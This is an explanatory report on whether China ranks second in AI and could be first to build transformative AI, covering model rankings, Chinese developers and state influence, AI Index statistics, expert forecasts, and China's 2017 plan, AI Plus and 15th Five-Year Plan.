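# China's position in transformative AI and the case that it could get there first

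## What is being claimed about China and advanced AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks which normally require human intelligence, such as writing text or computer code. Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading AI systems, and most comparisons put the United States first and China second. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report from September, gives the usual view that American developers have led for years in research and in what their systems can do. It adds that China is catching up quickly, although US-led restrictions keep it from getting the most advanced chips and chip-making machines. Some analysts think China could be among the first countries to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

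A reader can accept that China is second in AI today and doubt that it is catching up, or accept both claims and still doubt that it could be first. People often conflate the three, as if being second and gaining ground meant being on course to win.

### Three claims and the evidence each one needs

The claim that China is second in AI rests on a comparison made on a particular date. The answer depends on what is compared (the best systems, published research, chips, everyday use), and a rank doesn't show the size of the gap. Kimi K3, China's best-known model, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, ABC News reported, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models. All four companies are American, so China ranked second among countries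 on both dates. Rankings also cover only systems that outsiders can test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, notes that the public knows little about systems that companies use only internally.

Showing that China is catching up requires the same measurement at several dates. The most useful one is the capability lag, the time between a US model reaching a level of ability and a Chinese model reaching the same level. If the lag holds steady for three years, both countries are improving at the same pace and China is not catching up. Two informal judgments hint that the lag has shrunk, but they are no substitute for measurement. In mid-2024 Sihao Huang, then a technology policy fellow at the research organisation RAND, told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that Chinese language models were about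 one and a half to two years behind. In September 2026 Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile".

The claim that China could be first is a forecast about a system nobody has built. It needs evidence about which resources will decide the outcome, whether China will have them, whether its companies and leaders are trying, and whether American developers might slow down. A shrinking lag is weaker evidence than it looks, because some methods of catching up do not work for overtaking. The clearest case is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. This is cheap and effective, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that it needs an existing teacher and so cannot directly advance the state of the art. US officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial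 scale. To the extent that they are right, part of China's progress depends on American developers being ahead.

People who agree that China could be first may still disagree widely about the odds, since even a one-in-twenty chance is enough to make that claim true.

### First to what?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, but definitions differ on which people and how much work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes several concepts of AGI. One is a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A more demanding one is a system that matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures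 them with the kinds of tests psychologists use on people. The first country to build AGI by one definition may not be the first by another.

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker since renamed, which defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser wrote that most readers pictured something too small. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the change around the Black Death or the two world wars. He also allowed that developments in AI might lock in such an effect well before people feel most of it, much as the industrial revolution's course may have been nearly settled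 by 1810. It might therefore take decades to establish who was first. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of.

*Transformative AI*, an online reference entry by plex, Yaakov T and Worley, distinguishes AGI, which refers to what a system can do, from transformative AI, which refers to its effects on the world. China could therefore reach transformative AI first even with slightly weaker models, if it put them to work across its economy sooner. The first to reach AGI would be the laboratory with the most capable system, wherever its customers are.

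### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a computer program that has learned from examples. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models, in practice specialised chips and the data centres that house them.

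Developers first collect text, images and other material from across the internet, then filter out duplicates and harmful content. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model so that it learns general patterns of language and knowledge. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and it needs more compute than any other stage.

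Post-training makes the resulting "base model" useful. Engineers train it further on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Post-training needs a moderate amount of compute and a lot of skilled labour, though artificial training data is reducing the amount of labour needed.

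The model also uses compute each time it answers a user. Reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use more compute per question. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, staff and compute.

Since early 2025, a growing share of progress has come from post-training and from extra compute when models are used. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026, only three months after K3, is K3 with further post-training (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). This shift probably helps somewhat if a country is short of chips and has many engineers, but post-training also needs chips. Moonshot attributes the upgrade to significantly more computing power in post-training, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

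K3.1 Pro is also an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights, and run it on their own machines. With a closed model, users can only send requests to the developer's computers. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights.

### The Chinese developers and the state

Three of the developers that matter most here are start-ups, and four are large firms with other businesses:

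- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, is a start-up that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 as an offshoot of his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Its R1 model shook stock markets around the world in January 2025.
- Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, recently raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026).
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is a start-up that grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. It is on a US list of entities that face trade restrictions.
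- Alibaba, the e-commerce group, has a team that builds the Qwen models. Its open models are so widely used that Meta partly trained its own Muse Spark on Qwen, Fortune (2026) reported.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps most of its models closed. Its Doubao chatbot is China's most-used AI app and had 100 million daily users over the New Year holiday in February 2026.
- Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models. Fortune judged it a step behind its rivals, but it is also a major investor in DeepSeek.
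- Huawei, the telecommunications company, makes both the Pangu models and the Ascend chips, China's best-known alternative to American AI chips. It too faces US trade restrictions.

The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three well-known companies from other parts of the technology industry that are now building their own language models.

None of these seven is a government laboratory, but the state still influences them. Cheng and Lim (2025) studied this relationship in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, using company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents. The Communist Party's senior leadership sets the direction. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns that direction into policy, such as the national AI plan of 2017. Provincial and city governments then carry it out, mostly through subsidies,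 tax breaks and grants, and less often through commands. Where the state invests in a private AI firm, it typically holds a minority stake and seeks influence through board seats or special shares, while the founders run the business. The firms also help shape the rules that govern them.

DeepSeek's latest funding partly fits this picture. State investors, including China Mobile and China Telecom, supplied about 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan (roughly $16 billion) that it raised in its second round, up from 2% in the first, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that second-round investors received no voting rights, and Liang still holds 67.4% of the company, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). The investment therefore gave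 the state investors no formal control. Liang may still listen to them, and Cheng and Lim concede that public documents do not reveal every channel of state influence.

Government ministries and agencies control what a company may release. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, identifies the Cyberspace Administration of China as the main regulator. It writes most of the binding rules on AI and requires companies to register their models and test them before release. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across government. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses, and the Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on where the science is going. Sheehan stresses that real political power lies with the Party bodies above them.

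Huang found in 2024 that Chinese companies were spreading scarce chips over many rival models, instead of pooling them for one very large training run, and were undercutting one another on price. This was the opposite of the single national project that outsiders sometimes imagine. "China gets there first" would therefore most likely mean that one Chinese company does, under Chinese law and with some state money.

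### Why it matters where the first transformative AI appears

People who work on AI risk worry about systems that act in ways their makers did not intend, and about people who use powerful systems to do great harm. Where the systems are built affects who decides on the protections against both.

The developer is the first to decide how far to limit a model's dangerous capabilities. Before releasing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot chose to remove material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Mint reported that the model scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software weaknesses, a modest reduction from the 90.5% scored by a similar version without the safeguards.

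The two countries' laws focus on different risks. California requires developers to plan for the possibility that an AI system escapes human control or causes a large number of deaths. Chinese rules concentrate on information control and data protection, as Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explained in The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). This contrast has narrowed. According to Sheehan, over the past two years or so the Cyberspace Administration and the bodies under it have broadened their focus to include cyberattacks, AI agents and loss of human control, and they are now drafting technical standards on such risks. Open-weight models are harder to regulate in either country, because nobody can recall them after release and users can remove their safeguards.

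Where advanced AI is developed also determines which countries have to agree on safety measures. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* compares AI safety to a global public good. Everyone benefits from caution, but whoever is cautious bears the burden, so competing developers may cut corners. Huang's example is a country about to deploy an AI system that could speed up AI research. Events might then move very fast, and even a short lead could matter a great deal. He argued that while the United States is well ahead, it can slow down and regulate without worrying about being overtaken. If China draws level or leads, a pause in America alone no longer holds back the most advanced AI, and an effective pause needs Beijing's agreement and a way for each side to check on the other.

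That agreement would be hard to reach even with goodwill. The two governments announced a dialogue on AI after a summit in May 2026, but according to Sheehan's guide to possible Chinese counterparts, the officials best placed to talk to Americans often lack power, while those with power often lack the experience or inclination to talk. For now, he expects what each country does at home to matter more than any treaty between them. If he is right, it matters even more where transformative AI first appears, because that country's domestic rules would be the main outside check on it.

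## Do experts agree that China is second, and do they think it could be first?

### From third place to second

As recently as February 2018, the 80,000 Hours career guide *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* described China as probably the third most important country in developing and shaping transformative AI, after the United States and the United Kingdom. It considered the United Kingdom a contender only because DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, happens to have its headquarters in London.

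80,000 Hours has edited the guide since then but kept the ranking. Its newer guide to China and AI safety uses looser wording, calling China "one of the most important countries" in advanced AI and mentioning the UK and the European Union as places that might matter through their laboratories or their influence on global regulation. The older ranking had little published evidence behind it. In a note, 80,000 Hours says most experts seemed to think China lagged behind the United States, but names none of them. It also gives reasons the order might change, including state support, data from China's many mobile phone users and talent that might move there from overseas.

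Britain would not rank second today by number of notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists one from Britain in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States and 30 from China. The index counts DeepMind's research under Google in its tally by organisation. If its country count works the same way, much of London's output is added to the American total. China's move from third to second may therefore be partly due to how people classify one company.

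### What second place rests on

The AI Index is an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), and journalists quote it widely. These are its main comparisons between countries, from the chapters on research and on the economy:

| Measure | United States | China | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea, 5 |
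| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | Europe, $20.9 billion |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 1,953 | 161 | United Kingdom, 172 |
| Share of AI publications, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | Europe, 11.1% |
| Share of citations to AI publications, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% | Europe, 19.5% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 41 | Hong Kong, 15 |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | Europe, 3.0% |
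| Share of later citations to AI patents, 2010–24 | 51.9% | 29.8% | Japan, 6.9% |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | 34,200 | 295,000 | Japan, 44,500 |

China leads in publications, citations, patents and robots. It is second in notable models, and also in private investment if European countries are counted separately. People who rank China second in AI "overall" are giving more weight to leading models and private investment than to papers, patents and robots, usually without saying so. That is reasonable if the question is who will build the most advanced AI, but some of the figures are weaker than they look.

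The count of notable models comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that picks them by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or heavy citation. A country whose only notable model was far ahead of all others would score one. A few prolific companies also make up much of the count. Alibaba has 11 models, Google 12 and OpenAI 19.

The investment gap is by far the largest in the table, and it probably overstates the American advantage. Stanford HAI counts private funding rounds, such as venture capital, and leaves out Chinese "government guidance funds", which invest state money in favoured industries. By one estimate, these funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Even if they had invested all of it in the last ten of those years, that would add only about $18 billion a year to the Chinese figure, and at that rate the American figure for 2025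 would still be about nine times as large. The count also leaves out what large companies such as Alibaba and Google spend on AI from their own revenue.

The United States ranks fourth in the number of AI papers published, behind China, Europe and India, but it still has the most papers among the 100 most cited. The US count in that group fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while China's rose from 33 to 41. Stanford HAI counts Hong Kong separately and credits a paper to every place where one of its authors works. China and Hong Kong together therefore had between 41 and 56 of the top 100 in 2024, and may already have passed the United States. The volume figures are rougher, since they cover only English-language publications, 39% of which have no known country.

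China has a huge lead in the number of AI patents, but its lead is much smaller when patents are judged by their apparent influence. Ten years after publication, about 44% of Chinese AI patents are still uncited by later patents, compared with 19% of American ones. But inventors everywhere tend to cite patents from their own country, and researchers disagree about how well citations measure technical importance.

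China installed more industrial robots in 2024 than the rest of the world combined. But the International Federation of Robotics, which collects the data, defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable machine with at least three axes of movement, whether or not it uses AI. The installation figures are therefore better evidence about China's factories than about its AI.

In the index, Stanford HAI describes the United States as home to more AI talent than any other country, but the underlying dataset covers only talent outside China, so the claim provides almost no information about China.

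### How far the agreement goes

Analysts in the United States broadly agree that American companies build the best AI models and Chinese companies come next. A research centre at the bank JPMorganChase calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race" in which the United States remains ahead in frontier models. Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025), the report of a conference at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the United States as ahead in frontier models, computing infrastructure and capital, but behind in adoption and public trust. *Why America Wins*, by a group of forecasters called AI Futures Project, argues that the United States will win and relies heavily on compute to make that case.

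People in AI security agree that China is catching up but disagree about how quickly, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. Others replied that better test scores do not show that China has solved its shortage of computing power.

The specialists' view that China is second is not common knowledge among the public. Americans are three times as likely to say that China is more advanced in developing AI as to say the United States is, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), though many are unsure. Seth and Quaggin, in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*, put the share who choose China at more than a third. A poll by the British firm Public First, reported by Futurism,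 found that respondents in 11 of 15 countries believe China has overtaken the United States in AI capability and innovation. Americans were among the exceptions, with 51% naming their own country and 24% naming China. That is hard to reconcile with Pew's result, though differences in the wording of the questions may partly explain it. Polls like these measure reputation, since few respondents can have compared the models.

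A large survey of specialists asked how widely the ability to build frontier AI will be spread in 2035, but not whether China is second or could be first. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, collected 362 responses from its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Respondents gave their predictions on a scale from 0, meaning only two or three actors would be able to build frontier AI, to 100, meaning dozens would. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46% expected only a few actors to have this ability and 54% expected it to spread. Only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60.

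Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, suspect that cost explains the split. If better AI keeps coming from bigger models, more data and more compute, frontier models will stay too expensive for all but a few developers. If new algorithms or chips make frontier models small and cheap, many more developers can build them.

Neither answer shows who respondents think will be first. A respondent who expected two or three actors might have had three Californian companies in mind, or one American company and one Chinese. A respondent who expected dozens might still think that an American company will reach each new level before the rest. The survey comes closest to a ranking in a question about treaties. The most common answer was that a deal between the United States and China would be the most likely source of binding global rules on AI. Respondents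 who chose it treated the two countries as the powers that matter most, but did not rank one above the other.

Even with a better question, the sample would represent world opinion poorly. Brandt and Segal report that 84% of respondents were in North America and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific, and only about 230 people answered the optional questions about themselves. Of these, 17% gave AI or computer science research as their main field. Most respondents between 35 and 64 expected frontier AI to stay concentrated, but only 32% of those aged 65 or older did, so the overall majority expecting it to spread seems to depend on the oldest group.

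### Forecasts of who will be first

A few forecasting sites have questions about which company, rather than which country, will build AGI first. Metaculus, where volunteers publish probabilities and update them over time, opened one in August 2025. In *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), 61 forecasters gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 34.6% chance, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. By June 2026 the question had 78 forecasters, and the probabilities were 33.1% for Alphabet, 26.4% for Anthropic and 21.6% for OpenAI.

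The joint share of these three American companies rose from 74% to 81% in a period when many commentators were writing about China closing the gap. All Chinese developers together had at most 19% in June, and probably much less, because that remainder also included Meta, xAI and everyone else. These forecasters also think a state project is unlikely. On a separate question in 2026, 97 people on Metaculus gave an 11% chance that the group behind the first AGI would belong to any country's government project.

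Markets that use play money look similar. The Information reported that Google DeepMind was the favourite in two of them on the site Manifold.

These numbers are limited evidence because the samples are small and self-selected, and some participants are hobbyists. The forecasters may also follow American companies more closely than Chinese ones. A question about countries drew even fewer forecasters, only 11. Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025) asks how large the American lead will be on several AI tests in January 2027, which assumes that there will be one.

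A good survey that asks AI experts which country will reach transformative AI first is hard to find. The closest is a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, whose panel includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and "superforecasters", who have strong records of prediction. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers the survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, gives forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but not of which country will build it first. The median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster said 2047.

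Who gets there first depends heavily on when AGI arrives. Forecasters on Metaculus, using a different definition, expected the first general AI system in late 2030. If they are right, China has about four years to overtake companies that are now ahead of it, and the long odds against Chinese developers make sense. If AGI is more than twenty years away, today's ranking is much weaker evidence of who will be first, since a ranking that put Britain second looked dated after only eight years.

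There is some reason to lean towards the earlier dates. The institute also asked its panel about a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability. The median expert expected the best model to manage 3.4-hour tasks by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos on 8 May, before the survey had closed, so most of the progress that the panel expected by the end of the year had already happened.

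### The view that China is winning

Some people disagree that China is second because they think it is already ahead or soon will be. In *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, Rogelberg (2026) quotes Mohit Kumar, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, who called China "the big winner in this tech war". His reasons were valuation, wider adoption of AI and an advantage in generating power. Valuation, the price of Chinese shares, is a reason to buy them but not evidence of who will build AGI. The other two reasons are relevant because an economy needs electricity to run AI and has to use AI widely before AI can transform it.

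JPMorganChase describes the same idea as a wager in which the United States is betting on the most advanced systems and China is betting that adoption, scale and AI in physical machinery will matter more in the end. Someone who agrees with China's bet can accept every measurement that puts American models ahead and still expect China to come out on top. The disagreement is then about which advantages will decide the outcome, and it corresponds to the difference between AGI and transformative AI.

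### The view that the race is ill-defined

Other critics object to ranking countries as first and second at all. According to Perry World House, participants in a panel on chips and US–China competition at the Pennsylvania conference called the "AGI race" ill-defined, with unclear timelines, metrics and "theories of victory". A theory of victory is an account of how the country that got there first would turn its lead into a lasting advantage. Without one, it isn't clear why arriving a few months earlier should matter.

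The forecasting questions illustrate the problem with metrics. *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* names as winner whoever achieves AGI and is the first to reveal it publicly, so a laboratory that kept its system secret for a year could lose to a slower rival. The Forecasting Research Institute's question requires more than half of its own panel to agree that AGI exists, which also requires a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much as human labour. A Chinese company could come first under one rule and second under the other.

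A writer in The Wire China goes further and calls the escalating race to AGI a "powerful, yet misleading narrative", partly because of the motives of those who promote it. Chief executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI have written that AGI is a few years away and that the United States must reach it before China, and their companies use the same argument to ask for new energy infrastructure. Their interest is a good reason to discount what they say about the stakes, but it does not show that they are wrong about who is ahead, which outsiders can check by testing the models.

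The objection is strongest against the vaguest claims, such as "China is winning the AI race", because nobody can say what would prove them false. It is much weaker against a claim that names a test and a date. Researchers can check whether a Chinese model can do in December what an American model did in June, even if the two countries have different goals.

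## What does China's national AI strategy say, and who carries it out?

The Chinese government set dated goals for AI in July 2017, when the State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan). Writers who believe that Beijing means to lead the world in AI by 2030 usually cite it. The plan, translated into English by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) in *Full Translation*, covers subjects from brain science to programming lessons in schools. Much of it is too vague to check, but its targets for the size of the AI industry are specific enough.

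### The 2017 plan and the meaning of "leading"

The State Council started from China's weaknesses. It wrote that the country lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, lacked high-end chips and had far too few leading researchers. It then set out three stages for catching up and moving ahead:

| By | Overall aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep in step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
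| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Lead the world in theory, technology and applications, as its "primary" centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

In its well-known 2030 goal, the State Council used "leading" broadly to mean influence in international research, a competitive industry, several world-class centres for innovation and training, and AI in use throughout production, government and defence. It named no rival to beat and no particular system to build first. The Chinese word translated as "primary" (*zhuyao*) can also mean "major", and Chinese has no articles, so the goal may be to become one of the world's major centres of AI innovation, which China arguably already is.

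### Which targets China has met

The 2025 target for the core AI industry was 400 billion yuan. Officials put the result at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $177 billion), three times that target and above the one for 2030. According to Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026), the figure is an estimate by a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also promotes the industry. The estimate depends heavily on which companies count as "core". The institute attributes 55% of the industry to applications, where that is hardest to decide. An accounting program with an added chatbot, for example, could count in full or not at all. Still, the estimate would have to be about three times too high for China to have missed the 2025 target.

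The 2020 target of 150 billion yuan was probably easy to meet too. The institute estimates that the industry grew 40% in 2025. If it had grown that fast every year since 2020, its size in 2020 would have been about 223 billion yuan, and slower growth would imply a higher 2020 figure. This assumes the definition of the industry stayed the same.

The other goals are harder to grade. The aim for 2020, keeping "in step" with advanced countries, has no agreed test. One aim for 2025 was for some Chinese AI technologies to lead the world, but the State Council had already written in 2017 that China led in speech and image recognition, so by the council's own account China had met that goal eight years early.

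China seems to have missed its most ambitious goal for 2025, which was for AI to become the main driving force of industrial upgrading and economic transformation. In October 2026 the industry ministry said that more than 30% of larger manufacturers use AI, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026), so most probably do not. A core AI industry of 1.2 trillion yuan is also equal to less than 1% of China's GDP, which is above 140 trillion yuan.

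The State Council also wanted the first AI laws and regulations in place by 2025. China has binding regulations on AI, but it still had no national AI law in November 2026, Caixin reported.

China easily beat its numerical targets, partly because the State Council had set them low. Beating them is weak evidence about China's rank in AI, since an industry can triple in size while its best models still trail those of other countries.

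### How a plan turns into action

A State Council plan is more like a list of priorities than a budget. The 2017 plan's chapter on resources contains no sums of money. The State Council wanted public funds to guide investment and the market to supply most of the money.

Ministries then write more detailed plans. The Ministry of Science and Technology was to run an office to carry out the 2017 plan. Five months after the plan came out, the industry ministry issued its own programme for 2018 to 2020, which Triolo and Kania describe in *Translation* as more immediate guidance with some concrete metrics. In November 2017 the science ministry also named four national champions: Baidu to lead on self-driving cars, Alibaba on smart cities, Tencent on medical imaging and iFlytek on speech. Each was to build a platform that other companies could use.

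Local governments adopt their own AI plans and subsidise local companies. Local officials have a personal interest in this because meeting Beijing's goals can help their careers. But since about 2021 or 2022, according to RAND's *China’s Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, shrinking local budgets have left less room for discretionary subsidies. The central government now relies more on mandates, targeted credit, tax incentives and procurement rules, and is trying to curb wasteful local incentives.

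The state also invests money directly, much of it through government guidance funds. A newer national AI fund has 60 billion yuan (roughly $9 billion), which is less than DeepSeek alone raised in its second round.

The national fund had disclosed three direct investments by October 2026, according to Caixin. It put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek's first round for less than 0.3% of the company, which the round valued at 350 billion yuan. It paid 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14% of Kling, the video-generation business of the short-video company Kuaishou. It also joined a funding round for Moonshot, but Caixin doesn't give the amount. The two known sums come to about 4% of the fund. Stakes this small signal official approval but can't finance a frontier developer. *我国人工智能核心产业规模超1.2万亿元* (王, 孙 and 杜, 2026) reported in December that the ministry hopes the fund will draw in private capital.

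No reliable total exists for Chinese state spending on AI. The security company Recorded Future judged in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* that government funding in China probably exceeds that of the American federal and state governments. That would probably offset only a small part of the American lead in private investment.

### How much Beijing steers

All this makes it easy to imagine a programme run from the top. For AI models, the history fits that picture poorly.

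Private companies were already enjoying an AI boom when the State Council released its plan in 2017. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), written by specialists within two weeks of the plan's release, describes Shanghai metro advertisements for English lessons taught by AI and investors' schedules filled with chatbot start-ups. The State Council made "market-dominant" one of the plan's basic principles and left the choice of technical route largely to companies.

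The planners also didn't pick the technology that mattered most. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, a month before the plan came out. The State Council's long list of research priorities did include language understanding, but only as one topic among many, such as swarm intelligence, brain-inspired computing and systems that combine human and machine intelligence. Hardly anyone foresaw in 2017 what language models would become, so it would be unfair to blame the planners. That early, they could only support a wide range of research and hope that some of it would succeed.

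The choice of champions had mixed results. Alibaba and Tencent were on the first list and are still among China's leading developers, but DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist when it was drawn up. State investors took a large part in DeepSeek's funding only in the second round, long after R1 had made the company famous.

Local governments also had a large role. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the early phase of Chinese AI policy the "Go-Go Era", a time of state planning, heavy investment and minimal regulation. Central and local governments both started initiatives, and together they mobilised ministries and technology firms. Carnegie adds that officials believed more strongly in this approach because of China's success with 5G mobile networks, where Huawei and ZTE had advanced with state support. But 5G may have been a poor guide, because building networks to an agreed standard is more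 predictable than inventing better AI.

There is also good evidence for the opposite view. RAND describes industrial policy under Xi Jinping as increasingly centralised, tied to security and driven by finance, which suggests that local governments have less freedom than they had in 2017. *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, goes further, arguing that the terms of state funding and the people who allocate it now have a disproportionate influence on what AI companies build.

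That is probably truer of companies that need state money to survive than of DeepSeek, whose founder has kept control. Beijing also probably has more influence over chips, data centres and state-owned customers than over model design. In *China's evolving industrial policy for AI*, Chan, Smith and colleagues find industrial policy at every level from chips to applications. They expect it to speed up China's progress, particularly through research, talent, subsidised computing power and support for applications, none of which requires the state to direct a laboratory.

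### AI Plus and its adoption targets

In August 2025 the State Council issued a second major strategy, the "Artificial Intelligence Plus" initiative, usually called AI Plus. It is mainly about getting people, companies and government offices to use AI. The State Council (2025) named six fields:

- science and technology, where AI should speed up discovery and the path from research to products
- industry, including farming and services as well as factories
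- consumption, through products such as smart cars, wearable devices and household robots
- people's livelihoods, with virtual teachers, health assistants and support for elderly people
- governance, from city services and disaster warnings to policing and pollution control
- global cooperation, including help for poorer countries and a larger role for the United Nations

The targets measure uptake. By 2027, AI is supposed to be broadly used in the six fields, and new smart devices and AI agents (software that carries out tasks for its user) are supposed to reach more than 70% "penetration". The figure for 2030 is above 90%, and by then the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth. The aim for 2035, which has no percentage attached, is for China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

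These percentages refer to devices and agents, not to shares of the economy that will run on AI. The State Council did not specify what they are percentages of, so they could be shares of people, companies or products sold. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could get much of the way to these percentages as people replace their old phones. The industry ministry plans to encourage this by promoting AI phones and computers through trade-in schemes, according to *去年AI核心产业规模超万亿元，工信部：让更多智能好物摆上货架* (陈, 2026).

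Official figures show how much the definition matters. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that coordinates AI Plus, said in July 2026 that AI penetration in key industries had passed 80%, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】發改委：目前重點行業AI滲透率破80%，「十五五」強化模型、算力等關鍵技術攻關* (2026). Three months later, the industry ministry gave its figure of just over 30% for larger manufacturers. Both figures may be correct, since the planning agency chose the industries and may count a company that has tried AI once, but neither measures how much work AI does in these companies.

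The State Council told every region and department to adapt AI Plus to local conditions, and agencies have since written plans for their own sectors. The industry ministry and its partners aim to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises in manufacturing, according to *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Under this plan, 陈 reports, the ministry has identified more than 1,000 promising uses of AI in 20 industries, including steel, cars and medicine, and has brought together more than 5,000 companies as possible buyers and suppliers. The planning agency and the National Energy Administration have made a similar plan for energy, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission*.

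Mining shows how the state can turn a general goal into a specific task. In November 2025 the State Council's general office told officials to open up more "scenarios", meaning real sites and customers on which companies can test new technology. In October 2026 the planning agency published a first list of 136 flagship projects, each with a real need, an organisation in charge and a clear goal. According to 經濟通, the mining projects will open more than 2,800 mines to suppliers of cloud computing, sensors and driverless vehicles. The state mainly contributes access to customers, which costs much less than a subsidy. The list is too recent to judge the results.

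### The 15th Five-Year Plan

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. The plan covers the whole economy from 2026 to 2030 and includes AI Plus, with the same six fields. None of its 20 main indicators, which include life expectancy, grain capacity and forest cover, measures AI. The closest is the share of core digital industries in GDP, which planners expect to rise from 10.5% to 12.5%. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, lists this indicator as "anticipatory", meaning a forecast that officials hope to reach, while the targets for grain and carbon emissions are binding.

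Many researchers found the new five-year plan more confident than the previous one. In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), researcher Meicen Sun recalls that five years earlier, Chinese science officials mainly worried about falling too far behind the United States. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) points out that the new plan is also the first since language models became popular and since the United States introduced export controls on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

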